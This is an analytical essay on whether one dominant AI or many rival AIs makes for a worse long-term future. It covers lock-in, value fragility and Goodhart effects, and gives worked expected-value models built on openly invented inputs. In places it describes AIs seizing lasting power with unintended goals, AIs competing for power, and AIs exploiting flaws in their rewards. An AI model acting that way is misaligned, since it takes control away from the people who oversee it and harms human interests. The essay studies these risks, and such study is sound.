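# How assumptions about value, time and risk decide which future is worse, one dominant AI or many rival AIs

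## The two futures and why people rank them differently

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence often sort possible futures by how many powers end up in charge. In one kind of future, a single AI, or a state or group that relies on AI, gains lasting control of the world. In the other, many human and artificial powers survive and continue to compete, bargain and sometimes fight. A single ruler may have the wrong goals, with nobody left who could correct them. If there are many powers, they may cause repeated disasters until the world can't recover from one. People who have thought hard about the question disagree over which future is worse, and much of the disagreement comes from unstated assumptions.

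### The terms

The first future is usually called a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. The concept is therefore broader than world government, and a singleton may be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom adds that it need not be a rigid bureaucracy. A machine singleton might only guarantee security in the background and leave people to pursue their own ends.

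In a multipolar world, several powers, human or AI, persist and none can overrule the rest. Today's system of states, several of which have nuclear weapons, is an example. A future version might contain a few rival AIs or a vast number of them.

Lock-in means that a goal or institution is fixed so firmly that it lasts for the whole period under consideration. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of a dominant power that builds an AI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution, puts the AI in control of the army and the police, and stores copies of it in many places. Singletons and lock-in often go together, but neither implies the other. A world dictator might later give up power. MacAskill also argues that if territory stays much easier to defend than to conquer, the first division of it among many owners could last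 indefinitely without a singleton.

A terminal catastrophe is an event after which civilisation can never regain the value it has lost. Human extinction is the clearest example, but people could also survive and lose their future. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a multipolar version, in which many AI systems of similar ability seek power in ways nobody intended. They compete and coordinate with one another, while humans permanently lose all say. Carlsmith does not think the number of AIs in charge settles how high the risk is. Even extinction may not be final. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. Whether that would make up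 for the loss depends on how much value one expects such civilisations to create.

A recoverable catastrophe is a disaster after which civilisation regains its former prospects. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, yet the countries that fought them rebuilt, and Bostrom notes that the wars led directly to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

### Why advanced AI might make a lock-in last

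Past rulers have not managed to make their regimes permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) uses that example and traces such failures to causes that advanced AI might remove: foreign powers invade, leaders die and their successors want something else, new technology favours new values, and soldiers change sides. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would not age and could staff both the army and the civil service. If the government it served had no rivals, there would be no foreign invasions either.

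Their argument starts with the institution's goal. A written constitution leaves gaps that later generations fill as they please, but an AGI-based institution could store its goal as a whole mind and consult that mind about cases the founders never imagined. Computers can preserve such a mind without loss through error correction. The simplest form stores every item several times and takes the majority reading. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of error, a majority of three is wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. A meteor strike on a data centre would damage every copy there at once, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world.

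The institution would then have to act on the goal. It could run on AI systems that share the goal, test them constantly and often reset them to earlier versions. In hard cases, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind and compare their verdicts. To survive, it could use its uncontested economic and military dominance to watch anyone who might build a rival institution or a weapon of mass destruction. If dust from an asteroid strike blocked the sun for some years, an AI civilisation with other sources of energy could carry on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goal for millions and perhaps trillions of years, and that alien civilisations are the most likely interruption.

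They argue that this is feasible but say much less about how likely it is. Their claim also assumes that people first learn to give an AGI the goal they intend, a problem the authors concede was unsolved when they wrote. They don't discuss whether an AI that had seized power with an unintended goal could keep that goal just as firmly, though it could presumably also use copying, testing and resetting.

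The main doubt is whether the AI's goals would drift. Error correction keeps stored data intact and makes programs run as written, but it doesn't prevent changes that arise when a program runs correctly, and an AI in charge of a changing world has to keep learning. New knowledge may leave its goals alone if they are separate from the rest of its thinking, but it might shift them if they run all through its habits of thought, as human values seem to. The concepts that define the goal might also change their meaning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that they have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate whatever internal drift it wanted to. As a fallback, an institution that feared drift enough could ban philosophy or halt technological progress altogether. That is why they are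 most confident about lock-in lasting millions of years on Earth, a span that complete stagnation would allow. But a civilisation that stands still to protect its goal will probably achieve less of what anyone values, so the most secure lock-in may also be a poor one.

Sceptics also object more broadly that civilisation has always been in flux and presumably always will be. MacAskill answers by comparing civilisation to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always settles in a single slot. He adds that a ruler need not secure the whole future at once. A government that can hold power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure the next forty. Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, would cover more than 10,000 years. This works only if the chance of losing power in each period keeps falling, because a steady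 5 per cent chance would leave only a 60 per cent chance of getting through all ten.

### One large gamble or many smaller ones

If lasting lock-in is possible, a singleton that locks in its goal is one large gamble whose result persists. A multipolar world faces repeated smaller gambles, such as a war between great powers, an engineered plague or an AI that escapes control. Most of these would leave survivors who can rebuild and learn, and mistakes in such a world are easier to repair. But successes are harder to keep, and even a small risk of terminal catastrophe becomes a large one if it recurs for enough centuries.

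A future with many rival AIs can also turn into one with a single dominant AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should be expected to enter one eventually. That state could be a singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he cites the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies.

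The leading AI developers are closely matched. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a scorecard of AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On another index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Either future is still possible, however, because even a small lead could soon become decisive if AI begins to improve itself very fast, as MacAskill argues.

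### Who prefers which, and on what ground

Bostrom does not rank the two outright. He argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable with many independent powers at the top. One such problem is arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war. Another is a race to colonise space, which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts would happen without a singleton and burn up the resources there. A singleton formed early enough could also stop one state or group from using a technological breakthrough to harm everyone else or seize their resources. It could also change which traits competition rewards if evolution would otherwise lead to ways of life that nobody would want.

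He weighs this against the danger that the singleton turns out bad. If a state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and better ideas eventually arrive from abroad. A bad singleton would make the whole civilisation bad, with no outside society to learn from. A good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies inside its borders. Trying to create a singleton is also risky, especially if one nation tries to do it by force against others that can fight back.

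In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer multipolar outcomes because they think humans are less likely to lose all power if at least some of the AIs share human values. They concede that persistent conflict among the AIs might reverse the ranking and make a single gamble on one AI safer.

Another argument for plural AI is historical. Societies with many centres of power have been resilient and have done the most for the freedom and welfare of their members, while some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from too much power in too few hands. On this reasoning, the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to entrust the future to one supremely powerful system, however well designed. This record deserves weight, but it comes from a period when no ruler could make a lock-in permanent and few groups could have built a weapon able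 to end civilisation. A plural future could include many different biological weapons.

Some people see serious danger in both futures. If one AI will hold permanent control, its makers get only one attempt to give it the right goal, and very few hard engineering problems have been solved on the first attempt without feedback. With many AIs, people can learn from early failures, and well-behaved systems may be able to contain a rogue one as long as attack is not much easier than defence. But an AI that spends part of its resources on helping people may lose ground to one that spends everything on its own growth, so even a world that starts well could get worse. This danger on both sides creates a problem for safety work, because measures that stop a badly aligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human values) from taking control also stop a well-aligned one from removing dangerous rivals.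 Preventing a takeover therefore makes a world of many rival AIs more likely, whether or not that world is safer.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists entrenched coordination failures among the risks of many rival AIs, and value lock-in and institutional stagnation among the risks of one dominant AI. Comparing the two lists requires some idea of how much harm each risk would do and for how long.

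### The assumptions underneath

Two people could agree on every forecast about AI and still rank the futures differently. One reason is that they may disagree about how much value is lost when an AI's goal is slightly wrong. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein divide AIs into those that are aligned with human values and those that are not, which leaves open how to judge an AI whose goal is nearly right. If such a goal would still deliver most of what matters when locked in permanently, a singleton (one dominant AI) may be a reasonable bet even when nobody expects perfection. But if value is fragile, so that a small error in the goal ruins almost everything, the same singleton is close to a total loss.

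Time matters as much. The historical case for plural AI draws on the past century or so, while *AGI and Lock-in* considers millions of years into the future. Someone who cares mainly about the next hundred years will treat a rare catastrophe from which people never recover as a remote possibility and a permanent tyrant as an urgent threat. Over a million years, the tyrant would still be in power, but the rare catastrophe would have had far more chances to happen. The meaning of "persistent conflict" also matters a great deal, because a series of wars from which people recover does far less harm over a long future than a single war from which they do not.

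People's attitudes to risk also affect how they rank the two futures. Bostrom objects that a singleton puts all the eggs in one basket. If every basket has the same chance of falling, spreading the eggs over ten baskets doesn't change how many we should expect to break, but it makes it unlikely that they all break together. That matters to someone who dreads the worst case, but not to someone who only maximises expected value. Bostrom also remarks that other states can help to repair a failed one. Repair reduces the expected loss itself, so this should count even with someone who is indifferent to risk.

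## Setting up the comparison with a worked baseline

We can see how much these assumptions matter by scoring each future and then changing one assumption at a time. On this scale, a very good future counts as 1 and an empty one as 0. We list the main ways each of the two futures could go, give each outcome a probability, and add up the value it would contain over the period that counts. A future's score is the sum of these values weighted by their probabilities, which gives the expected share of the best feasible value. The expected loss is 1 minus the score, so someone who maximises expected value prefers the future with the smaller loss.

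### What the scale measures

Nobody can measure the goodness of a whole future directly, so *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines it by gambles between the best feasible future and near-term extinction. If a 50–50 gamble is better than a guarantee of some future, the best feasible future is more than twice as good as the guaranteed one, which therefore scores below 0.5. The exact score is the probability of the best feasible future at which the gamble and the guarantee are equally good. For example, a future that is just as good as a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of the best feasible future scores 0.2.

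The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed estimate of how things could go. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, suggests that preventing extinction might be worth 75 per cent less if equally good civilisations would eventually replace ours. That replacement could take hundreds of millions of years, so we can ignore it over a period of 1,000 years.

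Choosing the two fixed points is like choosing the freezing and boiling points of water for a temperature scale. Whether the scale works at all depends on the moral view. The view has to meet four conditions, known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- For any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good (completeness).
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C (transitivity).
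- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- Mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, doesn't change which side is better (independence).

Some reasonable views don't meet these conditions, and the scores have no meaning under those views. A person might hold that a small, free society and a vast, less free one can't be ranked, and others reject the idea of impartial goodness.

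The definition also implies that if a guaranteed future scores less than 0.6, one should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction, even if the guaranteed future would be wonderful by today's standards. Many people will dislike this implication, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it makes their own view, that most futures fall far short of the best, hard to accept intuitively. Someone who recoils from gambling with extinction will give middling futures high scores, so the scale includes some caution before anyone picks a decision rule.

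A higher score for the singleton would also not be enough to show that anyone should try to build one, because hoping for a gamble is different from choosing it. MacAskill (2025) reprints the essay in *Better Futures* with a note that a person could judge that a gamble has the better prospects and still think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people.

### The singleton's score

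In the simplest case, a singleton that locks in its goal can go one of two ways. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the end of a race to build one in these terms: either we all die, or a glorious future follows that depends almost entirely on the values programmed in at the start. Let p be the chance that the locked-in goal is right, in which case the future scores 1. With the remaining chance, 1 − p, the goal is wrong and the future retains only a share s of the benchmark's value. The expected score is

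S = p + (1 − p)s

If s is zero, the score is just p. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reason similarly about safety. They imagine that one AGI in ten is aligned with human values, so a world under a single AGI has about a 10 per cent chance of being safe. If an AGI with the wrong goals still produced a fifth of the benchmark's value, the singleton's score in their example would be 0.28. The right figure for s is disputed and depends on how fragile value is.

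The length of the future doesn't appear in this formula. The goal never changes and nothing ever destroys the singleton, so the share of possible value achieved is the same in every century.

### The multipolar score

Modelling a multipolar world takes more inputs because its value changes over time. Let m be the value it achieves in undisturbed times, as a share of the benchmark. This may be well below 1 if the rival powers have imperfect goals or waste resources on competing. Recoverable catastrophes reduce that value by a share c, to m(1 − c). Terminal catastrophes strike at a rate of h per century, after which the world is worth nothing for the rest of the horizon, T.

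Suppose h is 0.05. The chance of getting through one century without a terminal catastrophe is then e^(−0.05), or about 95 per cent, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The chance of getting through t centuries is e^(−ht), which falls to 61 per cent after ten. But a catastrophe doesn't destroy the value that people enjoyed before it. What matters is the average chance of still being there across the whole period, and one finds this by integrating e^(−ht) from 0 to T and dividing by T. The result is (1 − e^(−hT))/(hT), and multiplying it by the value of the surviving world gives

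M = m(1 − c)(1 − e^(−hT))/(hT)

Over ten centuries at this rate, the average is 79 per cent. The world has a 39 per cent chance of ending within the period, yet it loses only 21 per cent of its value, because a catastrophe in the year 900 destroys only the last hundred years. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, criticises a cruder model that multiplies the full value of the future by the chance of never going extinct. That model assigns no value to futures that end in extinction, even though surviving for a long time first is clearly better than nothing. For each period, Sittler's own model multiplies the chance of reaching it by the number of beings then alive and the average value of their lives. The formula for M is a special case in which the product of the last two stays constant.

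The philosopher David Thorstad uses a closely related model in *High risk, low reward*. His Simple Model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same extinction risk r, with no final date. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, that is four centuries' worth of value, and at 0.1 per cent it is nearly a thousand. If we set the risk at 5 per cent and stop Thorstad's sum after ten centuries, we get 7.6 centuries of value, against 7.9 from the average above. Most of the difference arises because Thorstad doesn't count any value from the century in which extinction happens.

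### The baseline

The inputs in this table are invented. They are deliberately set close to the point where the ranking reverses, so the result is not evidence about which future is more likely to be worse.

| Input | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the singleton's goal is right | 0.4 |
| s | Value retained under a wrong goal | 0.2 |
| m | Value of the multipolar world in undisturbed times | 0.8 |
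| c | Share of that value lost to recoverable catastrophes | 0.25 |
| h | Rate of terminal catastrophes | 0.05 per century |
| T | Horizon | 10 centuries |

The figure for c comes from supposing that a recoverable catastrophe strikes every two centuries and destroys fifty years' worth of value, a quarter of the total. That loss could take the form of fifty years of total ruin or a century at half the usual value.

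For the singleton, S = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. For the multipolar world, recoverable catastrophes reduce the value from 0.8 to 0.6, and multiplying this by the average survival chance of 0.787 gives M = 0.47. The expected losses are 0.48 for the singleton and 0.53 for the multipolar world. The singleton is slightly better, even though its goal is more likely to be wrong than right.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) contains a similar comparison with the opposite result. In its example, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. The paper splits the effect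 of the decision into the change in the chance of existential catastrophe and the change in how good the future is if no such catastrophe happens. If we count the future without a world government as 1, the extra safety adds 0.01 and the loss of quality subtracts 0.05, so the world government is the worse option.

The same split shows why the singleton scores higher in the baseline. Moving from the multipolar world to the singleton removes the terminal hazard, which is worth 0.13. It also lowers the value of a surviving world from 0.6 to an expected 0.52, a loss of 0.08, so the net gain is 0.05. Removing the hazard is worth much more here than in the bioterrorism example, partly because the hazard is higher and partly because it recurs every century. If the 1 per cent risk of bioterrorism returned in each of the next ten centuries and a world government removed it every time, the protection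 would be worth almost 5 per cent of the future's value, about as much as the government would reduce that value.

### Where the ranking reverses

A break-even value is the value of one input at which the two scores are equal, with the others held fixed. For p, the probability that the singleton has the right goal, it is about 0.34. Anyone who accepts the rest of the baseline but puts p below that should prefer the multipolar world. The baseline value of p is only six percentage points higher, a small difference for a quantity that nobody knows how to estimate well.

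The multipolar world scores higher if h is below the break-even value of about 0.029 per century. At that value, terminal catastrophes would occur about once every 3,400 years on average, compared with once every 2,000 years in the baseline.

Published estimates of extinction risk fall on both sides of this line. *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts two economists' views: Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. Stern's figure corresponds to an h of about 0.1 per century, which would lower M to 0.38. On Ng's view, h would be at most about 0.01 and M at least 0.57. Their disagreement is therefore enough to reverse the ranking. Someone who found Stern's figure and a tenth of it equally credible could average the two scores to get 0.475, which still leaves the singleton ahead.

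Neither economist was estimating the danger from rival AIs, however, which could be much greater or much smaller. Some estimates of the risk this century are far higher, such as Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which Thorstad cites. But Ord's figure can't simply replace h, because it covers a single century and includes outcomes that a singleton could cause, such as a permanent tyranny.

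### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas favour the singleton in some ways. They give it a full 1 if its goal is right, even though the benchmark is a future at the 99.99th percentile. If a right goal achieved less than about 0.88 on average, the multipolar world would score higher. MacAskill would probably think the baseline scores both worlds too highly, since he expects a future in which humanity survives to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one.

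The formulas also assume that the singleton faces no terminal hazard of its own. A rate of about 0.02 per century, perhaps from a natural disaster or a failure inside the AI, would be enough to remove its lead. The formulas leave out the danger of creating a singleton, which could involve a war, and the possibility that the multipolar world later becomes a singleton, for better or worse.

Value might grow over time. Thorstad considers a version of his model in which the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. If both futures and the benchmark grew like this, S would stay at 0.52, but M would fall to about 0.44, because a terminal catastrophe would cut off the most valuable centuries. The hazard could also fall as people learn from disasters, or rise as new weapons appear.

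Perhaps the most serious omission is the possibility of futures worse than extinction. The retained value of 0.2 is an average over many possible wrong goals, a few of which might produce enormous suffering. To illustrate how moral views differ, Moorhouse and MacAskill score the worst feasible future at −1 on two views and −10,000 on a third, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad. On the third view, a one-in-100,000 chance that the singleton produces that future would lower the singleton's score by 0.1 and put the multipolar world ahead. A multipolar world might produce terrible futures too.

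### If the lock-in ends

The baseline also assumes that a wrong goal stays in place for the full 1,000 years. If it is instead replaced after 500 years by a world worth 0.8, the wrong branch averages 0.5, with 0.2 for the first half and 0.8 for the second. S then rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, an increase almost four times the singleton's original lead. If the change came after 900 years, S would be 0.56.

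The figure of 0.70 generously assumes that the new world suffers no catastrophes and that only wrong goals end. If a multipolar world with the baseline's hazards followed the singleton, it would average only 0.53 over the remaining 500 years, and S would be 0.62. If right goals also ended after 500 years, and the same hazardous world followed in both cases, S would be 0.53, hardly more than with a permanent lock-in.

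After AGI arrives, bad regimes may not fall sooner than good ones. More people would normally want to overthrow a bad regime, but MacAskill points out that a ruler could then design the population to endorse it. He also thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether a particular regime does. A new government that inherited the old one's values might still achieve only 0.2, so the fall of a bad singleton raises the score only if its values also fail to persist.

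## How much value a slightly wrong permanent goal destroys

In the baseline, a singleton with the wrong goal has a retained value, s, of 0.2. This is an average over very different AIs, from one that turns the world into junk to one that gets almost everything right but makes a single moral mistake. Some researchers believe in value fragility, the claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values is worth little by the right ones. If they are right, even the second AI would leave almost nothing of worth, so s is close to zero and the multipolar world comes out ahead.

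### Yudkowsky's argument

The idea goes back to *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. To show why, he imagines minds that have all human values except one.

A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the right feelings but not care whether they are about anything real. It would feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend when neither had happened. A third might value everything people value except conscious experience. It would make genuine discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure whether this last mind is possible. He claims that more than one human value would ruin the future if it were missing,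 but not that every one would.

Yudkowsky argues that most goal-directed minds would explore only while it helped them find better options, then repeat the best one they had found. This is his answer to the objection that any intelligent mind should like novelty because exploring is useful. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how we happened to evolve. A mind without that wish would not notice that its goal was mistaken and repair it, since nothing in it would want the missing value back, which makes the argument especially relevant to lock-in.

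Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand at all, and he thinks the future will look like that if things go right.

But his examples are narrower than his conclusion. Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's remark that they are all rather specific ways of being slightly different. Each one removes a whole component of human value. An AI that liked novelty a little less than people do would also be slightly wrong, and nothing in the examples shows that its future would be dull. Yudkowsky has claimed more broadly elsewhere that if one took an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly, but that claim needs a separate argument.

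### Three claims that are easy to run together

Carlsmith points out that this picture rests on several assumptions, three of which matter here. The first is fragility, the claim that small differences in values lead to very different outcomes under strong optimisation. The second is that agents don't come to agree, however long and carefully they think about their values. The third is that real agents will optimise that strongly.

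Each of these could be false even if the others are true, and they affect different inputs. If reflection did lead to agreement, an AI that started with roughly the right values could reason its way to the right ones. That would raise p, the chance that the locked-in goal is right. If values are not fragile, or if the AI never pushes its goal very far, s is higher.

Yudkowsky argues against agreement on the grounds that failed predictions expose an AI's false beliefs, but nothing similar exposes a bad goal. When an AI resolves the contradictions in its values, it could therefore settle on any of a great many consistent goals, including ones that fit all its training cases and go badly wrong in others.

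Carlsmith observes that this reasoning would apply to humans too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with a simulated life inside a machine, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ethics would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, get on well in daily life with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might remove all sentient life from it. If tiny differences in values would ruin the future, nobody can safely trust it to anyone else, or even to themselves a year from now.

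Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a worthless goal. That could be because people's values would converge if they reflected on them, which nobody has shown, or because a goal can be somewhat wrong without destroying most of the value. If the second explanation holds for the differences between one human's values and another's, it may also hold for the differences between humans' values and those of some AIs.

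Even if reflection does lead to agreement, it has to come before the lock-in. Moorhouse and MacAskill say a future could lose most of its value if the first generation permanently fixes its unreflective values.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Yudkowsky's cases all involve a missing value, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the AI's goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

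They prove that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little, use the freed resources for something in its goal and score higher, so the state couldn't have been final.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of these four values, but because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than wellbeing, so the designers put only those two in the goal.

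Suppose, using invented starting values, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the AI shifts resources towards its goal, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, diversity and wellbeing end at zero, and the total is 14.1, less than at the start. Someone who watched only the early stages would conclude that the goal was good.

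But 14.1 is still 71 per cent of the best possible total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions to get an unlimited loss. Roughly, the first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and the second is that at least one attribute the goal omits can fall very low. The first tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each further gain in revenue adds less value or requires giving up more of something else. The second depends on what the goal omits. If neglected wellbeing can fall far below zero, into deep misery, the total can fall far below zero too.

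The same model also has two solutions. If the AI had to leave the omitted attributes exactly as it found them, every gain by its own measure would be a gain for people, but this is hard to arrange when nobody can list those attributes. Alternatively, people could revise the goal at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to steady improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources, if each new goal includes the attributes people currently care about most, and if the world changes slowly compared with the revisions. A permanent goal rules out this second solution, so in this model the harm comes as much from the goal's permanence as from what it omits.

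### When a goal goes wrong in only a few places

A goal could also include everything people value but get some of it wrong. The philosopher Neth criticised the omitted-attribute model in 2026 for leaving out such goals. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) includes them and examines how accurate a goal must be to rule out a disaster.

The simplest example is an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 to only the second turning, 0.4 to only the first turning, and 0 to both turning, which makes them crash. The AI agrees about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash even though it is right about three-quarters of the possible states.

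Cross and colleagues prove that this can happen in any finite world in which people regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally. Misjudging a single state is enough to allow the worst outcome. A junction with 20 switches has just over a million settings, so even a training process that guaranteed the AI would agree with people on 99.9999 per cent of them could produce an AI that picks the worst one. If people do regard some states as perfect, the AI would have to misjudge every one of those as well, so a looser guarantee can be enough to rule out the worst outcome.

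These theorems show that disastrous goals can pass a strict test, but not how often they would, which depends on where the errors fall. Imagine that an AI can bring about any of a million states, whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. It values 99 per cent of them correctly and gives each of the other 10,000 a random value between 0 and 1. About 1,000 of these random values will exceed 0.9, so the AI's favourite state is almost certainly one it has misjudged. The true value of that state is 0.45 on average, the same as for a state picked at random and half of what people could have had.

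Most arguments for fragility rely on this mechanism, called extremal Goodhart after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. As Carlsmith describes it, the AI's values and the right ones correlate within a limited range of familiar options. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, where they may stop correlating. If they do, the state that scores highest by the AI's values is no better in expectation than a random one. In the invented example, a random state is worth 0.45. In the real universe, most possible arrangements of matter contain no life, so a random one would be worth about zero. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the two sets of values stop correlating.

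The loss depends greatly on how large the AI's errors are in individual states. Suppose its valuation is never off by more than 0.05 in any state. At worst, it overrates its favourite state by 0.05 and underrates the best one by 0.05, so however hard it optimises, its favourite is at most 0.1 worse than the best. The railway AI, by contrast, was off by a full point in one state. A "slightly wrong" goal can be wrong by a little everywhere or by a lot in a few places, and only the second kind leads to ruin.

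*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a theoretical paper, models an AI's measure of success as the true goal plus an error. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. In the worst cases, the expected value of the true goal falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the usual assumption that the error is independent of the true goal. If extremes are rare in both, dropping this assumption doesn't change the kind of effect optimisation has. For the case where extreme errors are common and extreme values of the goal are rare, the paper gives an example in which too much optimisation does harm.

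There is also some experimental evidence. Cross and colleagues cite a 2023 study that measured how much over-optimisation worsens results in GPT-3-family language models, and many recorded cases of AIs that exploited flaws in their rewards. The effect is real, but these experiments involve limited tasks, so we can infer little from them about the size of s for a goal that governs the world.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, formulate the much stronger hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They ask which formal models could be used to study it. If the hypothesis were true and the AI left no valuable successors, s would be close to zero for almost any wrong goal that was locked in.

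Cross and colleagues therefore recommend limiting optimisation rather than relying on training alone. One proposal is a quantiliser, an AI that picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options instead of taking the best one. In the example with a million states, a quantiliser would pick a misjudged state only about 2 per cent of the time and achieve 0.85 on average, against 0.45 for the AI that maximises. Fragility is much less of a danger if the ruler limits its optimisation this way.

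### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for fragility without assuming anything about how AI works. They suggest that the value of a future may be several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In the recommendation example, the final state kept 71 per cent of the best possible sum, but the product of the four attributes would be zero because two of them are zero.

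In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so with five factors the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while the best future in a thousand scores about 0.48. With that best future as the benchmark, the average future achieves about 6.5 per cent of it. An s of 0.065 would lower the singleton's score to 0.44 and put the multipolar world ahead.

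In this model, many small errors can do as much damage as one large error. If a goal is 90 per cent right on each of five factors, the product is 0.59. With twenty such factors, it is 0.12. If a goal is 10 per cent right on one factor and perfectly right on the rest, the product is 0.1.

The possible errors that Moorhouse and MacAskill list are much less strange than filling the universe with paperclips. An AI could be wrong about what makes a life go well, which might be good experiences alone, good experiences along with knowledge, friendship and beauty, or getting what you want. Today these theories usually lead to the same choices, because money, health and education help on all of them. But a civilisation that could design new minds could fill the world with beings in permanent bliss who had no friends and knew nothing. That might be close to the best feasible future on the first theory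 and nearly worthless on the second. An AI could also be wrong about how many people there should be, whether digital minds have rights, or how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Most people today might well consider an AI with one of these errors aligned.

The model's assumptions bias its result in different directions. Its factors can't go below zero, so it leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. It also treats the factors as independent, which seems doubtful for a single ruler, since an AI that reasoned well about happiness would probably reason well about autonomy too. If the quality of its moral reasoning set all five factors to the same random number, the average product would be one-sixth, or 0.17. With an s of 0.17, the singleton would score 0.50 and stay ahead, so the assumption of independence is enough by itself to change which future scores higher.

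### Why the target may be narrow

How much value a wrong goal preserves also depends on which moral view is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if it ranks a wide range of futures nearly as high as the best one, and fussy if it ranks only a narrow range that high.

On a linear view, the greatest value that resources can produce is proportional to their quantity, so twice as many galaxies could hold twice as much value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach over the very long run. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

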